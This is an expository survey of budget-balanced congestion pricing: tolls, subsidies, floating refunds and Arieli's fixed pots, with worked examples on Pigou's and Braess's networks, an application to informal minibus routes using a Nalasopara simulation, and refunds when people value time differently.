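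Most traffic patterns a planner would want are minimal. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004) show that tolls can induce any traffic pattern that minimizes a function of segment traffic, as long as the function never falls when traffic rises. Total travel time is one such function, and a measure of noise or pollution that rises with traffic is another. They find the tolls by solving a linear program of manageable size, even when there are many types of user who value time differently.

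Every excluded flow involves wasted travel. Suppose two suburbs each have their own road to the city, with a link between them in both directions, and the planner wants some drivers from each suburb to go through the other. Let a road's cost be its travel time plus its toll. Drivers from the first suburb will take the detour only if the second suburb's road costs less than their own by at least the cost of the link, and drivers from the second suburb need the reverse. These conditions cannot both hold if the link's cost is positive. A subsidy equal to the link's travel time reduces that cost to zero, and the planner's pattern is then an equilibrium if the two city roads have equal costs.

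Negative tolls therefore make it possible to support any flow, because a subsidy equal to the travel time on every segment makes all routes free, so no driver has a reason to switch. But if the subsidies around a loop exceed the time it takes to drive it, a driver can profit by circling, which is one reason to be careful with Arieli's method in networks that have cycles.

*Carrots or Sticks?* (2019) proves that when the planner limits the size of each payment, subsidies achieve at least as good a price of anarchy as tolls under the same limit, and a strictly better one when the limit binds. However, a pure subsidy scheme needs outside money, so the theorem does not show how well budget-balanced transfers would perform under such a limit.

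When traffic varies over time, tolls can support more traffic patterns, even without subsidies. In *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026) consider drivers who share a destination and weigh travel time against money, over a limited period in which tolls can change from moment to moment. If every road takes some time to travel even when empty, tolls can support any flow in which no traffic leaves the destination after reaching it. Drivers might circle a block at equilibrium, for example, to wait for a toll to fall.

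### Several origins and destinations

When trips have different endpoints, a planner can balance the budget over all of them together or separately for each origin–destination pair. Arieli's step no longer works directly, because lowering the tolls on roads out of one origin also benefits traffic passing through from elsewhere, and might attract more of it.

Overall balance is still possible whenever nonnegative tolls can support the target. Suppose such tolls raise revenue R, and let C be the total travel time. Subsidies equal to every segment's travel time also support the target, at a cost of C. Because the conditions for support are linear, any weighted average of the two schemes supports it. Giving the subsidies a weight of R/(R + C) makes net revenue zero. On Pigou's roads, R is 1/4 and C is 3/4, so the weight is 1/4 and the result is the familiar toll of 1/4 on one road and subsidy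 of 1/4 on the other.

It is harder to guarantee that one set of fixed tolls never runs a deficit as demand changes. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that such tolls exist for their family of cost functions when there is one origin–destination pair, and they extend the result to several pairs that satisfy an ordering condition.

Balancing each pair separately stops one group from paying for another, but it does not ensure that everyone gains. In Milchtaich's example of two bridges, the toll of 3 on the left bridge raises about 2.06 per agent, all of it from the larger group, and the effect on each group depends on how the planner returns it:

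| | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No toll | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal refund to everyone | 7.44 | 1.44 | 5.94 |
| Each group gets back what it paid | 6.75 | 3.5 | 5.94 |
| Refunds of 2.55 and 0.6 per person | 6.95 | 2.9 | 5.94 |

An equal refund harms the larger group. Balancing the budget separately for each group harms the smaller one, because its bridge now carries extra traffic and it paid no tolls that could be refunded. The scheme in the last row leaves both groups better off, but its budget balances only overall, because some of the larger group's money goes to compensate the smaller group.

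If a target allocation lowers total travel time and the planner can tell the groups of travelers apart, the money can be divided so that every group is better off. Fees charged at the start and end of a trip distinguish the groups only partly. With two origins and two destinations, there are four origin-destination pairs, and setting the total fees for three of them determines the fourth.

### When the target is the only equilibrium

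Under the conditions so far, agents at the target allocation have no reason to leave it, but they may not reach it, because the same transfers might support other equilibria.

Fixed transfers add a constant to each road's cost without changing its slope, so the game still has a potential function. As in the game without transfers, strictly increasing costs make the traffic on each road the same in every equilibrium, and it must match the target's because the target is itself an equilibrium. The split across routes can still vary where routes share roads, but revenue from road tolls depends only on the traffic on each road, so the budget balances in every equilibrium.

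The equilibrium on Pigou's network is unique even though one road has a constant cost, because the other road's cost rises with traffic. With two constant-cost roads, it is no longer unique. Suppose the roads take 20 and 30 minutes regardless of traffic, and the target is an even split. The formula gives a toll of 5 on the faster road and a subsidy of 5 on the slower one, so both cost 25 however the agents divide, and every split is an equilibrium. If 80 percent choose the subsidized road, the planner loses an average of 3 per agent, and no agent gains by switching.

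If costs fall with use, which the standard model rules out, the target can even be unstable. Suppose a bus runs more often when more people take it, so that a trip costs 1 − x/2 when a share x rides, while driving always costs 1. For an even split, the formula gives a fare of 1/8 on the bus and a subsidy of 1/8 for driving. Both options then cost 7/8. But if slightly more than half the agents ride, the bus becomes cheaper and everyone moves to it. If slightly fewer ride, everyone drives and the planner pays each driver 1/8.

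Even a unique equilibrium does not remove the risk of a deficit while agents are away from the target. If a share yᵢ of agents is on route i, revenue per agent is

y₁(c̄ − c₁) + y₂(c̄ − c₂) + … = c̄ − (y₁c₁ + y₂c₂ + …),

where the cᵢ are still the travel times at the target. The planner therefore loses money when agents lean too far towards the routes that are slow at the target. In the three-route example, a split of 40, 30 and 30 percent instead of 50, 30 and 20 costs the planner 2 per agent, and with everyone on the slowest route the loss reaches 13. To avoid such losses, the transfers have to change with the number of agents on each route.

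## Keeping the budget balanced whatever agents choose

Fixed transfers that balance only at the target normally produce a surplus when a planner first introduces them. In an equilibrium without tolls, every agent is already on a fastest route, so no other allocation has a lower average at the equilibrium's travel times. Moving to the target lengthens travel times on routes that gain traffic and shortens them on routes that lose it, which raises the target's average relative to the old allocation's. At the target's travel times, the old allocation's average is therefore no higher than the target's, so the revenue formula at the end of the last section cannot give a deficit. On Pigou's roads, everyone pays the toll of 1/4 on the first day, and each driver's cost rises from 1 to 1.25.

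The planner runs a deficit later if agents overreact. On that first day, the wide road costs 0.75 after the subsidy, so every driver has a reason to switch. If 70 percent switch at once, the planner runs the deficit of 0.1 from the first section's example. If an accident closes the narrow road, everyone collects the subsidy and the planner loses 1/4. Arieli objects to surpluses as well as deficits, because money the planner keeps is lost to the agents.

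Letting each toll respond to the traffic on its own road does not solve the problem by itself. Sandholm, in *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, constructs a family of tolls of the form

w · x · c′(x) − (1 − w) · c(x),

a weighted average of the marginal-cost toll and a subsidy equal to the travel time. If the number of drivers is fixed, some weight w gives zero revenue at the optimum. On Pigou's roads it is 3/4, which leads to a toll of x/2 on the narrow road and a subsidy of 1/4 on the wide one. But with only 30 percent of drivers on the narrow road, the deficit is 0.13, slightly more than with the fixed transfers.

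Outside traffic, *Fair Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment* designs payments for games with finitely many players. These payments add up to zero for every combination of actions, so a planner can use them often at no cost "even if some players behave unexpectedly".

### A refund that moves with traffic

Marginal-cost tolls with an equal refund to every agent balance the budget in every state if both the tolls and the refund are computed from current traffic. An agent on route i then pays mᵢ − m̄, as in the last section, but mᵢ and m̄ are now the current toll and the current average toll, not their values at the optimum. These payments average to zero however the agents divide among the routes. On Pigou's roads, each driver on the narrow road pays x − x² and each driver on the wide road receives x².

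Sandholm gives this solution in a footnote to *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (2004), remarking that with a continuum of agents, budget balance "can always be achieved trivially". As before, an equal refund doesn't change how the routes compare.

The refund works with any tolls, including fixed ones. In the three-route example, the transfers were +7, −3 and −13, and when agents split 40, 30 and 30 percent across the routes, the scheme cost the planner 2 per agent. A floating refund would add 2 to everyone's payment, making the transfers +9, −1 and −11.

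With marginal-cost tolls, the potential function is still total travel time, which is also the total cost that agents bear because the payments cancel out. If agents adjust gradually, each moving to a cheaper route, their average cost therefore falls throughout the adjustment. With fixed transfers, average cost can rise during the adjustment, as it did on the first day, from 1 to 1.25.

Lahkar and Mukherjee (2020), in *Dominant Strategy Implementation in a Large Population Public Goods Game*, apply the same idea to contributions to a public good. The planner pays each person the value that their contribution has for others, minus the population average of that value. The net payments sum to zero whatever people report about themselves. Lahkar and Mukherjee call the subtracted average "strategically irrelevant" because no individual can change it.

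The shares need not be equal, as long as they do not depend on the route an agent chooses. Bandhu and Lahkar (2022), in *A Large Population Approach to Implementing Efficiency with Minimum Inequality*, study the overuse of a common resource and find that equal refunds are enough for efficiency, but that larger refunds to people with higher effort costs can also reduce inequality. Those refunds rely on people's reports of their own costs, which limits how unequal the refunds can be.

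The drawback of a floating refund is that every driver's net payment depends on traffic everywhere. A jam across town changes the revenue and therefore everyone's refund. Drivers can ignore this when they choose a route, and the planner can pay the refund at the end of the month. But the planner has to count traffic on all tolled roads, and drivers cannot know their net payment when they set out.

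### Arieli's fixed pots

In a 2014 working paper, Arieli looks for transfers that balance in every state, with each road's transfer depending only on that road's traffic. A fixed matrix sets how much each user of one road pays to the users of another, who share the money equally. The amount depends only on the receiving road, so everyone not on road i pays the same sum, qᵢ, to those who are.

On parallel routes there is an easier way to picture this. Suppose the users of route i also pay qᵢ, and immediately get it back as part of their shared receipts. Every agent then pays the same fee S, which is the sum of all the qᵢ, and each route has a fixed pot qᵢ that its users divide equally. With a share xᵢ of the agents on route i, each of them pays a net amount of

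S − qᵢ/xᵢ.

The budget balances as long as every pot has an agent to claim it, because the agents pay in S per head of population and the pots pay out the same amount.

To support a target, the planner chooses pots that reproduce the balanced transfers from the last section. Write x*ᵢ for the target share on route i and κᵢ for the balanced transfer there. Setting S − qᵢ/x*ᵢ equal to κᵢ gives

qᵢ = x*ᵢ(S − κᵢ).

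The κᵢ average to zero at the target, so these pots add up to S for any S. The planner can therefore choose any fee at least as large as every κᵢ. A smaller fee would make some pots negative, so the users of those routes would split a fixed bill. If few agents used such a route, each would owe a lot, and they could all leave it.

On Pigou's roads, κ is 1/4 on the narrow road and −1/4 on the wide one. A fee of 1/4 gives pots of 0 and 1/4. This is the scheme from the first section, where drivers on the wide road share the toll revenue. In the three-route example, a fee of 7 gives pots of 0, 3 and 4. If users split 40, 30 and 30 percent across the routes, the net payments are +7, −3 and about −6.3. The third route has more users than planned, so its subsidy shrinks, while the payments on the other two stay the same.

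### Why the target is the only equilibrium

The game still has a potential function. Each route contributes the area under its cost curve, as before, minus qᵢ · ln(xᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this extra term is −qᵢ/xᵢ, which is each user's share of the pot. The fee adds only a constant. On Pigou's roads the potential is

x²/2 + (1 − x) − ¼ · ln(1 − x).

Its slope is negative below x = 1/2, zero at x = 1/2 and positive above, so selfish switching leads to the even split from either side.

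The term −qᵢ · ln(xᵢ) is strictly convex when the pot qᵢ is positive, and the area under a cost curve is convex because travel times never fall as use rises. If the fee exceeds every κᵢ, all routes used at the target have positive pots, and the potential has a single lowest point. That point is the only equilibrium, and it must be the target because all routes used there have equal costs by construction.

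Pots can therefore make a target the only equilibrium in cases where fixed transfers also allow others. In the last section's example of two roads that always take 20 and 30 minutes, a toll and subsidy of 5 made every split an equilibrium. If every agent instead pays a fee of 5 and those on the slower road share a pot of 5, only the even split is an equilibrium. For example, if 80 percent of the agents take the slower road, each of them pays 5 and receives 6.25, for a net cost of 28.75. The faster road costs 25, so they would gain by switching.

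Shared pots can also stabilize some targets when costs fall with use. In the example where a bus trip costs 1 − x/2, fixed transfers made the even split unstable. Suppose instead that every agent pays a fee of 1/4, and that bus riders split a pot of 1/16 equally while drivers split one of 3/16. If 60 percent of the agents ride, the bus costs each rider about 0.85 after the fee and the pot share, while driving costs about 0.78, so riders start switching to driving. The even split is again the only equilibrium.

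A larger fee makes the pots larger and strengthens the pull towards the target, without changing anyone's net payment at the target. The stronger pull is a disadvantage if conditions change and the target becomes outdated. In the earlier example of repairs to Pigou's wide road, varying marginal-cost tolls kept the best share, 0.3, on the narrow road, for an average travel time of 0.51. With a fee of 1/4, the pots lead to a share of about 0.26 and a time of 0.512, which is nearly as good. With a fee of 1, the share is 0.42 and the time is 0.524.

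The pots also balance only for a fixed number of agents. If 20 percent more drivers than expected use Pigou's roads, their fees bring in 0.3 and the pot pays out 0.25. With 20 percent fewer, there is a deficit of 0.05. The planner could scale the pots to the total number of drivers, but then the payment on a road would depend on more than its own traffic. A floating refund adjusts to the number of drivers automatically.

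### Nearly empty routes

When only a few agents share a fixed sum, each receives a very large payment. The table lists the net payment on Pigou's narrow road and then on the wide one under each of three schemes.

| Share on the narrow road | Fixed toll and subsidy | Planner's balance with fixed transfers | Marginal-cost toll and floating refund | Fee of 1/4 and pots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25, −0.25 | −0.10 | 0.21, −0.09 | 0.25, −0.11 |
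| 0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25, −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09, −0.81 | 0.25, −2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.25, −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01, −0.98 | 0.25, −24.75 |

When 99 percent of drivers take the narrow road, each driver on the wide road receives a payment of almost 25 times that road's travel time. As the wide road empties, this payment grows without limit.

With three or more parallel routes, this is unavoidable if the budget balances in every state and the transfer on each route varies continuously with that route's traffic alone. When a few agents move from one route to another and everyone else stays in place, the revenue lost on the first route must equal the revenue gained on the second. The loss depends only on traffic on the first route and the gain only on traffic on the second, and the two traffic levels can vary independently because other routes can absorb the difference.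 Revenue on every route must therefore change by the same constant amount, S, for each agent who joins or leaves it.

It follows that the revenue from route i is Sxᵢ minus some constant qᵢ, so the transfer per user is S − qᵢ/xᵢ, the formula for pots. If payments had a limit, revenue from a route would shrink to zero as the route emptied, so every qᵢ would be zero. Their sum S would then be zero as well, and there would be no transfers at all. (With only two routes, the traffic on one reveals the traffic on the other, so the floating refund on Pigou's roads can be both local and limited.)

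Arieli caps what each user of a route can receive from users of other routes. With a cap of 1 on Pigou's roads, the budget balances as long as at least 20 percent of drivers are on the wide road. If only 10 percent are, the other drivers pay 0.225 and the planner pays out 0.1, leaving a surplus of 0.125. The cap never causes a deficit, and if it is high enough, the target is still the only equilibrium. Arieli also outlines an argument that the money lost while agents adjust approaches zero as the cap rises, because they spend less time in states where the cap applies.

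That argument assumes agents adjust continuously. If drivers choose a road once a day and all start on the narrow one, nobody claims the pot on the first day, and the planner keeps 1/4 per driver no matter how high the cap is.

The planner can instead refund the surplus equally to all drivers. In the example with 10 percent on the wide road, each driver gets back 0.125, so the net payments are 0.125 on the narrow road and −1.125 on the wide one. The budget then balances in every state, and all payments are bounded. Payments depend on traffic elsewhere only while the cap applies.

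### Extending the pots to networks

The working paper states its theorem for any network with one origin, one destination and no cycles, but one step of the algebra holds only for parallel routes. In that step, Arieli replaces the total traffic on the other segments with 1 − xₑ, where xₑ is the traffic on segment e. This is correct only if the traffic on all segments adds up to 1. In Braess's network, every driver crosses two or three segments, so the sum is between 2 and 3.

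The matrix still balances the budget there, because every payment goes from one road user to another. But the payment on each segment now depends on the total traffic on all segments, so the proof's potential function no longer applies to the game. Charging S − qₑ/xₑ on each segment instead would make drivers pay the fee two or three times, but the pots would pay out only once. Arieli published the theorem in *Dynamic Games and Applications* in 2015, and the abstract still describes a general road network.

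A different construction, which the working paper does not contain, gives the promised result. Agents pay the fee once, when they enter the network, and the planner sizes the pots as follows:

1. Take the marginal-cost tolls at the target, or any other nonnegative tolls that support it.
2. Give each junction a value equal to the largest total toll on any way of reaching it from the origin. The value then rises along every segment by at least that segment's toll.
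3. Give each segment a pot equal to its target traffic times the amount by which the rise exceeds the toll.
4. Set the entry fee equal to the sum of the pots.

At the target, each user of a segment receives the rise in value along it minus its toll. On every route, these rises add up to the value of the destination. Agents therefore receive that value minus the tolls on their route, and all pay the same fee. The cost differences between routes are the same as under the original tolls, so all used routes cost the same.

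Segments that the target leaves unused have no pot, so their users receive nothing. To match the original tolls, these users would have to receive the rise minus the toll. That amount is never negative, so the segments are no more attractive than they were under the tolls. The budget balances whenever every segment with a pot has at least one user. The potential is again the areas under the cost curves minus the terms qₑ · ln(xₑ). If travel times strictly increase with traffic, the target traffic is the only equilibrium.

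Researchers who study tolls often assign values to junctions. Graf and colleagues do this for traffic that varies over time, and set tolls so that all routes from a given junction to the destination cost the same. Bhaskar and colleagues use a related fact to remove negative tolls. If a line divides the network and every route crosses it once, adding the same amount to the toll on each segment that crosses the line raises the cost of every route equally.

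The construction requires a network without cycles because values cannot keep rising around a cycle. Most street networks have cycles, so their planners would need a floating refund or another method.

In Braess's network, the marginal-cost tolls are 1/2 on each of the two congestible roads. The origin has a value of 0, both midpoints 1/2, and the destination 1. Each of the two roads with a constant delay gets a pot of 1/4, the other roads get none, and the entry fee is 1/2. At the target, half the drivers share each pot, so they get their fee back and are left with only their travel time of 3/2. A driver who took the shortcut would have a travel time of 1 but would pay the fee and receive nothing, for the same total of 3/2.

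Suppose traffic is away from the target, with 40 percent of drivers on each outer route and 20 percent on the shortcut. Each outer-route driver receives 0.625 and pays 0.5, for a net gain of 0.125. The shortcut drivers fund these gains by paying 0.5 each. Including travel time, each outer route costs 1.475 and the shortcut costs 1.7, so drivers leave the shortcut.

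## An application to minibus drivers choosing routes

Budget-balanced tolls and subsidies can also redirect drivers who choose routes to earn money. Private minibuses carry at least half of public transport passengers in many cities in developing countries (Conwell, 2022, *Privatized Provision of Public Transit*). Their drivers tend to crowd onto the lucrative routes and leave less profitable ones short of service. Jalota and Tsao (2026), in *Informal and Privatized Transit*, model this as a congestion game and prove that tolls on some routes can pay for subsidies on others.

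### Drivers who compete for riders

A continuum of drivers chooses among a fixed set of routes for the length of a morning or evening peak. Each driver fills the vehicle at the start of a route, drops everyone at the end and returns empty for the next load. This matches practice in Lagos, where 96 percent of minibuses leave the terminal only when full, according to research that Jalota and Tsao cite.

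Crowding in this model means that too many drivers compete for the same riders. Travel times do not depend on how many vehicles use a route. A route's total profit is the number of riders it carries times the profit per rider, which is the fare minus the operating cost per rider. The drivers on the route share this total equally. At equilibrium, all drivers earn the same profit, and no unused route offers more.

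Riders choose between the minibus and an outside option with a fixed cost, such as walking. If there are too few vehicles, riders must wait or travel at an inconvenient time. Jalota and Tsao adapt the economist William Vickrey's 1969 model of rush-hour queues at a bottleneck, in which travelers weigh time in the queue against arriving too early or too late. In their version, a route's capacity depends on how many drivers choose it, whereas Vickrey's bottleneck has a fixed capacity.

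### How ridership depends on the number of drivers

Suppose Λ riders want to use a route, and their preferred arrival times are spread evenly over a peak of length Δ. Each vehicle holds F riders and takes time r for a round trip, so x drivers can carry xF/r riders per minute. Let k = rΛ/(FΔ) be the number of drivers needed to carry everyone on time.

If the minibus is no better for riders than the outside option, they will not wait at all. Ridership then rises in proportion to the number of drivers until it reaches Λ at k drivers. If the minibus is better, riders will accept some delay, and drivers can work before and after the peak. Let S be the minibus's advantage, measured in minutes of waiting, and let e and d be the costs of arriving one minute early or late, relative to one minute of waiting. With fewer than k drivers, ridership is

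(xF/r) · [Δ + S · (1/e + 1/d) · (1 − x/k)],

up to a maximum of Λ. The square bracket is the length of time the route operates.

For example, suppose 1,200 riders want to arrive during a two-hour peak, and each vehicle holds four people and takes 20 minutes for a round trip. Fifty drivers can then carry everyone on time. If riders refuse to wait, 25 drivers carry 600 of them. If the minibus has an advantage of 15 minutes, e is 0.61 and d is 2.4, the route operates for about 15 minutes longer and the same 25 drivers carry 677. With an advantage of 80 minutes, 37 drivers can carry all 1,200, although many riders wait or arrive at the wrong time.

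An extra driver never lowers a route's ridership or raises the profit of the drivers already there. If riders are willing to wait, each extra driver lowers profit per driver. Otherwise, profit per driver stays constant up to k drivers and then falls.

### What uncoordinated choices cost

Suppose 100 drivers choose between a short route with 500 riders and a long one with 900, and riders will not wait. Each rider earns the driver a profit of 2 on the short route and 1 on the long one. Ten drivers can carry all 500 riders on the short route. The long route needs 90 drivers, who each earn 10.

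At equilibrium, all 100 drivers take the short route. They share a profit of 1,000, so each earns 10 and cannot earn more on the long route. If 90 of them moved, their total profit would rise to 1,900, because the other ten could still carry every short-route rider.

Jalota and Tsao prove that the best total profit is never more than twice the equilibrium total. The proof splits the routes into two groups. Routes with at least as many drivers at equilibrium as at the optimum earn at least as much at equilibrium, so their combined profit at the optimum is at most the equilibrium total. Every other route has more drivers at the optimum, so each driver there earns no more than the common equilibrium profit. Even if all the drivers were on these routes, they would together earn at most the equilibrium total. The bound is tight, because the ratio in the example approaches 2 as the share of drivers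 needed on the short route shrinks to zero.

The loss of riders can be larger. The best possible ridership is at most 1 + p_max/p_min times the equilibrium ridership, where p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest profits per rider on any route. In the example, this bound is 3 and the actual ratio is 1,400/500 = 2.8. The bound is tight for every value of p_max/p_min, so the ratio of best to equilibrium ridership can be arbitrarily large if p_max/p_min can.

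Neither measure includes the time riders spend waiting. Total welfare is the sum of riders' gains and drivers' profits. The bound for it is 2 plus the largest ratio, across all routes, of riders' advantage from the minibus, measured in money, to the profit per rider.

### Tolls and subsidies for drivers

As in the earlier formula for earnings, each route's toll is its profit per driver minus the average across all drivers. With 10 drivers on the short route and 90 on the long one, profits per driver are 100 and 10, and the average is 19. Each driver on the short route therefore pays a toll of 81, and each driver on the long route receives a subsidy of 9. The tolls raise 810, which covers the subsidies, and every driver earns 19.

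Jalota and Tsao prove that such a scheme can support any allocation of drivers, including one that guarantees each neighborhood a minimum number of vehicles. The planner first computes the target allocation, then the profit per driver on each route under that allocation, and finally the transfers. Only the first step can be difficult. It is quick if the planner wants to maximize total profit or ridership, because each extra driver on a route adds no more riders than the one before. For harder aims, the planner can use an approximately optimal target, and the equilibrium will be as close to the optimum as that target is.

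Drivers can earn less if the planner maximizes ridership instead of profit. Suppose a driver can carry 10 riders at a profit of 3 each on one route, or 20 riders at a profit of 1 each on another, and both routes have plenty of riders. Without tolls or subsidies, every driver takes the first route and earns 30. To maximize ridership, the planner can put a toll of more than 10 on the first route. Every driver then takes the second route and nobody pays the toll. Ridership doubles, but each driver earns only 20.

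Some drivers might then quit. Jalota and Tsao show that if every route in use at the target pays at least a driver's minimum acceptable wage before transfers, every one of those routes still does after transfers. Transfers can also make an unattractive route acceptable. A driver who refuses to work for less than 15 would reject the long route at its usual profit of 10, but accept it at 19 after transfers.

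If the planner introduced the toll of 81 while all 100 drivers were still on the short route, each would owe about eight times their earnings, unless a floating refund returned the surplus.

Another problem is that the higher earnings may attract new drivers. The long route already carries all its riders, so a new driver there would collect the subsidy without adding any passengers. With 50 more drivers and the same transfers, about 140 would end up on the long route and the planner would lose roughly 417. A city would therefore have to limit the number of drivers or adjust the transfers as that number changes.

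### Why a unique equilibrium may only approach the optimum

The target is the only equilibrium if, on every route, riders strictly prefer an uncrowded minibus to the outside option and drivers make a positive profit on each rider. Profit per driver then falls whenever a route gains drivers, so drivers have a reason to return if they move away from the target.

If riders will not wait, profit per driver can stay constant as drivers switch routes, and other equilibria may appear. Suppose the example has only 80 drivers. The best allocation puts 10 on the short route and 70 on the long one, which serves 1,200 riders. Average profit is 21.25, so the toll is 78.75 and the subsidy 11.25. But with fewer than 10 drivers on the short route, every vehicle on both routes can still fill, so every driver still earns 21.25. Even if all 80 take the long route, nobody gains by switching. Ridership is then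 only 800, and the planner pays out 900 in subsidies and collects no tolls.

Changing the fixed transfers cannot remove these equilibria without also losing the target. The target is an equilibrium only if the two transfers differ by exactly 90, and the other allocations are also equilibria at that difference.

Jalota and Tsao solve this by aiming for slightly more drivers than the short route needs. With a target of 11, the toll falls to about 69.8 and the subsidy to 11.1. If the short route dropped below 10 drivers, each remaining driver would earn about 30 after the toll, compared with 21 on the long route, so others would join. The target is now the only equilibrium, but the eleventh driver carries no extra passengers, and the long route loses 10 riders. In a continuum, the planner can make the excess as small as desired but not zero, so ridership or profit comes arbitrarily close to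 its optimum without reaching it.

Sharing the toll revenue equally among the long-route drivers would produce the exact optimum in this example. If the short route had only 5 drivers, the shared subsidy would fall from 11.25 to 5.25. Long-route drivers would then earn 15.25 but could earn 21.25 by switching to the short route.

### Setting fares instead

In many places, governments and drivers' associations already regulate fares. A fare change alters both what drivers earn and how many people want to ride.

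For a planner who wants to maximize ridership, fares work almost as well as transfers. The lowest possible fares just cover operating costs, so they attract the most riders but leave drivers with no profit and no reason to prefer any route. Tiny fare increases that differ by route then lead drivers to the best allocation. Jalota and Tsao prove that equilibrium ridership can come arbitrarily close to the highest a planner could achieve by choosing both fares and drivers' routes.

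Drivers earn almost nothing under this scheme. If they require a minimum wage, the planner can set the fare on each route to the lowest that pays that wage. The best ridership compatible with the wage is then still an equilibrium, and it is the only equilibrium if fares on the routes in use stay below the most that riders would pay.

Fares are less effective at raising total profit. If the planner could assign routes as well as set fares, the best total profit could be almost twice what the planner can get by setting fares alone. In the example with 100 drivers, suppose that fares are already the highest riders will accept, and that cutting the long route's fare would not attract enough riders to make up for the lower fare. The planner can move 90 drivers to the long route by cutting the short route's profit per rider from 2 to 0.2, so that the ten drivers left on the short route earn 10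 each. The long route then has full service, but total profit stays at 1,000.

| | Drivers on the short and long routes | Profit per driver | Riders served |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100 and 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Toll of 81 and subsidy of 9 | 10 and 90 | 19 | 1,400 |
| Lower fare on the short route | 10 and 90 | 10 | 1,400 |

Both policies make the short route less attractive to drivers. The toll passes the money to other drivers, while the fare cut leaves it with the short route's riders.

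The March 2026 version of Jalota and Tsao combined tolls and subsidies with direct control of a modest share of the drivers, to represent cities where public transport runs alongside informal services. It did not include fare-setting.

### A simulation of Nalasopara

Jalota and Tsao apply the model to shared auto-rickshaws in Nalasopara, a suburb on the edge of Mumbai. Kandathil, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Transit Tales*, describe it as one of the region's poorest and most densely populated areas. The data cover 18 routes between a railway station and residential neighborhoods, from 5 p.m. to midnight. A local NGO supplied the travel times and fares.

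Most of the other inputs are estimates. Jalota and Tsao set operating costs at 80 percent of fares, based on drivers' spending. They estimate demand from the 2011 census by counting the people within walking distance of each stop and assuming that 40 percent commute by train, which gives about 90,000 riders. They value riders' time at 2.5 rupees a minute and take the costs of early and late arrival from a 1982 study.

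Nobody counted the drivers, so the simulations cover every number from 100 to 2,000. With 750 to 1,250 drivers, the model predicts an equilibrium profit of around 250 rupees each (about $2.63), which is roughly what drivers report. This match helps narrow down the likely number of drivers but is only a weak test of the model.

For most numbers of drivers up to 1,300, total profit at the simulated equilibrium is 9 to 23 percent below the optimum, and ridership is 9 to 29 percent below. Above 1,300, there are enough drivers to serve everyone even without coordination, and the losses disappear. The results are similar when demand is up to 20 percent higher or lower.

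Jalota and Tsao convert the losses into 25 to 75 rupees per driver and 8,000 to 26,000 fewer riders served. For the rider figures, they assume that the optimum would serve all 90,000 riders, which overstates the loss when there are too few drivers to serve everyone.

These losses are far smaller than the theoretical worst case. The highest profit per rider is three times the lowest, so the ridership ratio could in theory be as high as 4, but in the simulations it is mostly between 1.1 and 1.4. The factor of three comes from assuming that profit is 20 percent of the fare on every route, and it could be different if costs take a larger share of the fare on some routes than on others.

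Another assumption weakens drivers' incentive to move towards the target. Jalota and Tsao base the cost of the outside option on walking time, but cap it so that riders would give up the auto-rickshaw if fares rose by more than 25 percent. On a route with a fare of 20 rupees, riders would therefore accept a delay worth at most 5 rupees, or two minutes of waiting. By the ridership formula, this lengthens the seven-hour service by at most about four minutes. Profit per driver then falls by only about 1 percent as a route goes from almost no drivers to enough for everyone. The theorem still guarantees a unique equilibrium, but drivers would lose very little by staying on the wrong route.

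In the simulations, the planner can also change fares, up to 25 percent above their current level. With 1,000 drivers, the planner can guarantee each a profit of up to 450 rupees without losing many riders. If the guarantee is higher, the routes cannot support all the drivers, and both ridership and total profit fall.

Nalasopara has not tried any of these policies. Jalota and Tsao do not compare the model's predicted split of drivers across routes with the real one, so the losses are estimates of what selfish choices could cause there, and no one has measured them directly.

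### Collecting the tolls

Jalota and Tsao turn to fares because it is hard to monitor which routes informal drivers take and how much they earn. In the example, an honest driver on the short route keeps 19 after the toll. A driver who works that route but claims to be on the long one would avoid the toll and collect the subsidy, for a total of 109.

Fare rules are easier to enforce because passengers can see what they pay, but drivers break them too. Azmi (2026), in *Dombivli RTO Crackdown*, reports that officials near Mumbai fined 18 auto-rickshaw drivers a total of 47,000 rupees for allegedly charging 5 rupees more than the approved fare. The officials made the checks after passengers complained, and some drivers reportedly kept overcharging. Citizen Matters' *Shared autorickshaws* describes illegal stands in Mumbai whose operators set their own fares and routes.

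Tracking vehicles may be less of an obstacle than getting drivers to cooperate. An article on the World Bank's Development Impact blog uses GPS data on more than 19,000 South African minibuses, collected by a company that finances them. In Johannesburg, associations of minibus operators already informally agree to share revenue on routes between their territories. According to the article, however, weak enforcement and a lack of transparency may still leave those routes with too few vehicles.

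## Refunds when people value time differently

The schemes so far convert time into money at the same rate for everyone. When people's rates differ, a toll sorts them by how much they value time. Suppose half the agents on Pigou's roads are hurried and value a unit of time at 3 units of money, while the other half are patient and value it at 1. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road and travels for 1 unit of time, which costs a hurried agent 3 and a patient agent 1.

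When the agents split evenly, the narrow road is half a unit of time faster than the wide one. That saving is worth 1.5 to a hurried agent and 0.5 to a patient one, so any toll between those amounts puts the hurried group on the narrow road and the patient group on the wide one. A toll of 1 leaves each hurried agent 0.5 better off than with no toll. The patient agents still travel for 1 unit of time, so they gain nothing until the planner returns the money. An equal refund of 0.5 to everyone lowers costs to 2 for each hurried agent and 0.5 for each patient one.

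The optimum now depends on whether the planner minimizes total travel time or its total money value. If only a fifth of the agents are hurried, an even split still minimizes total travel time. But delay on the narrow road has a higher money value when hurried people use it, so the split that minimizes total money value puts only 30 percent of agents there, including all the hurried ones and a few of the patient ones. Compared with an even split, this raises average travel time from 0.75 to 0.79 but lowers its average money value from 0.95 to 0.91. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2023), in *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes*, give the toll that achieves this second optimum. It is the usual x · c′(x) times the average value of time among the road's users, here 0.3 · 7/3 = 0.7.

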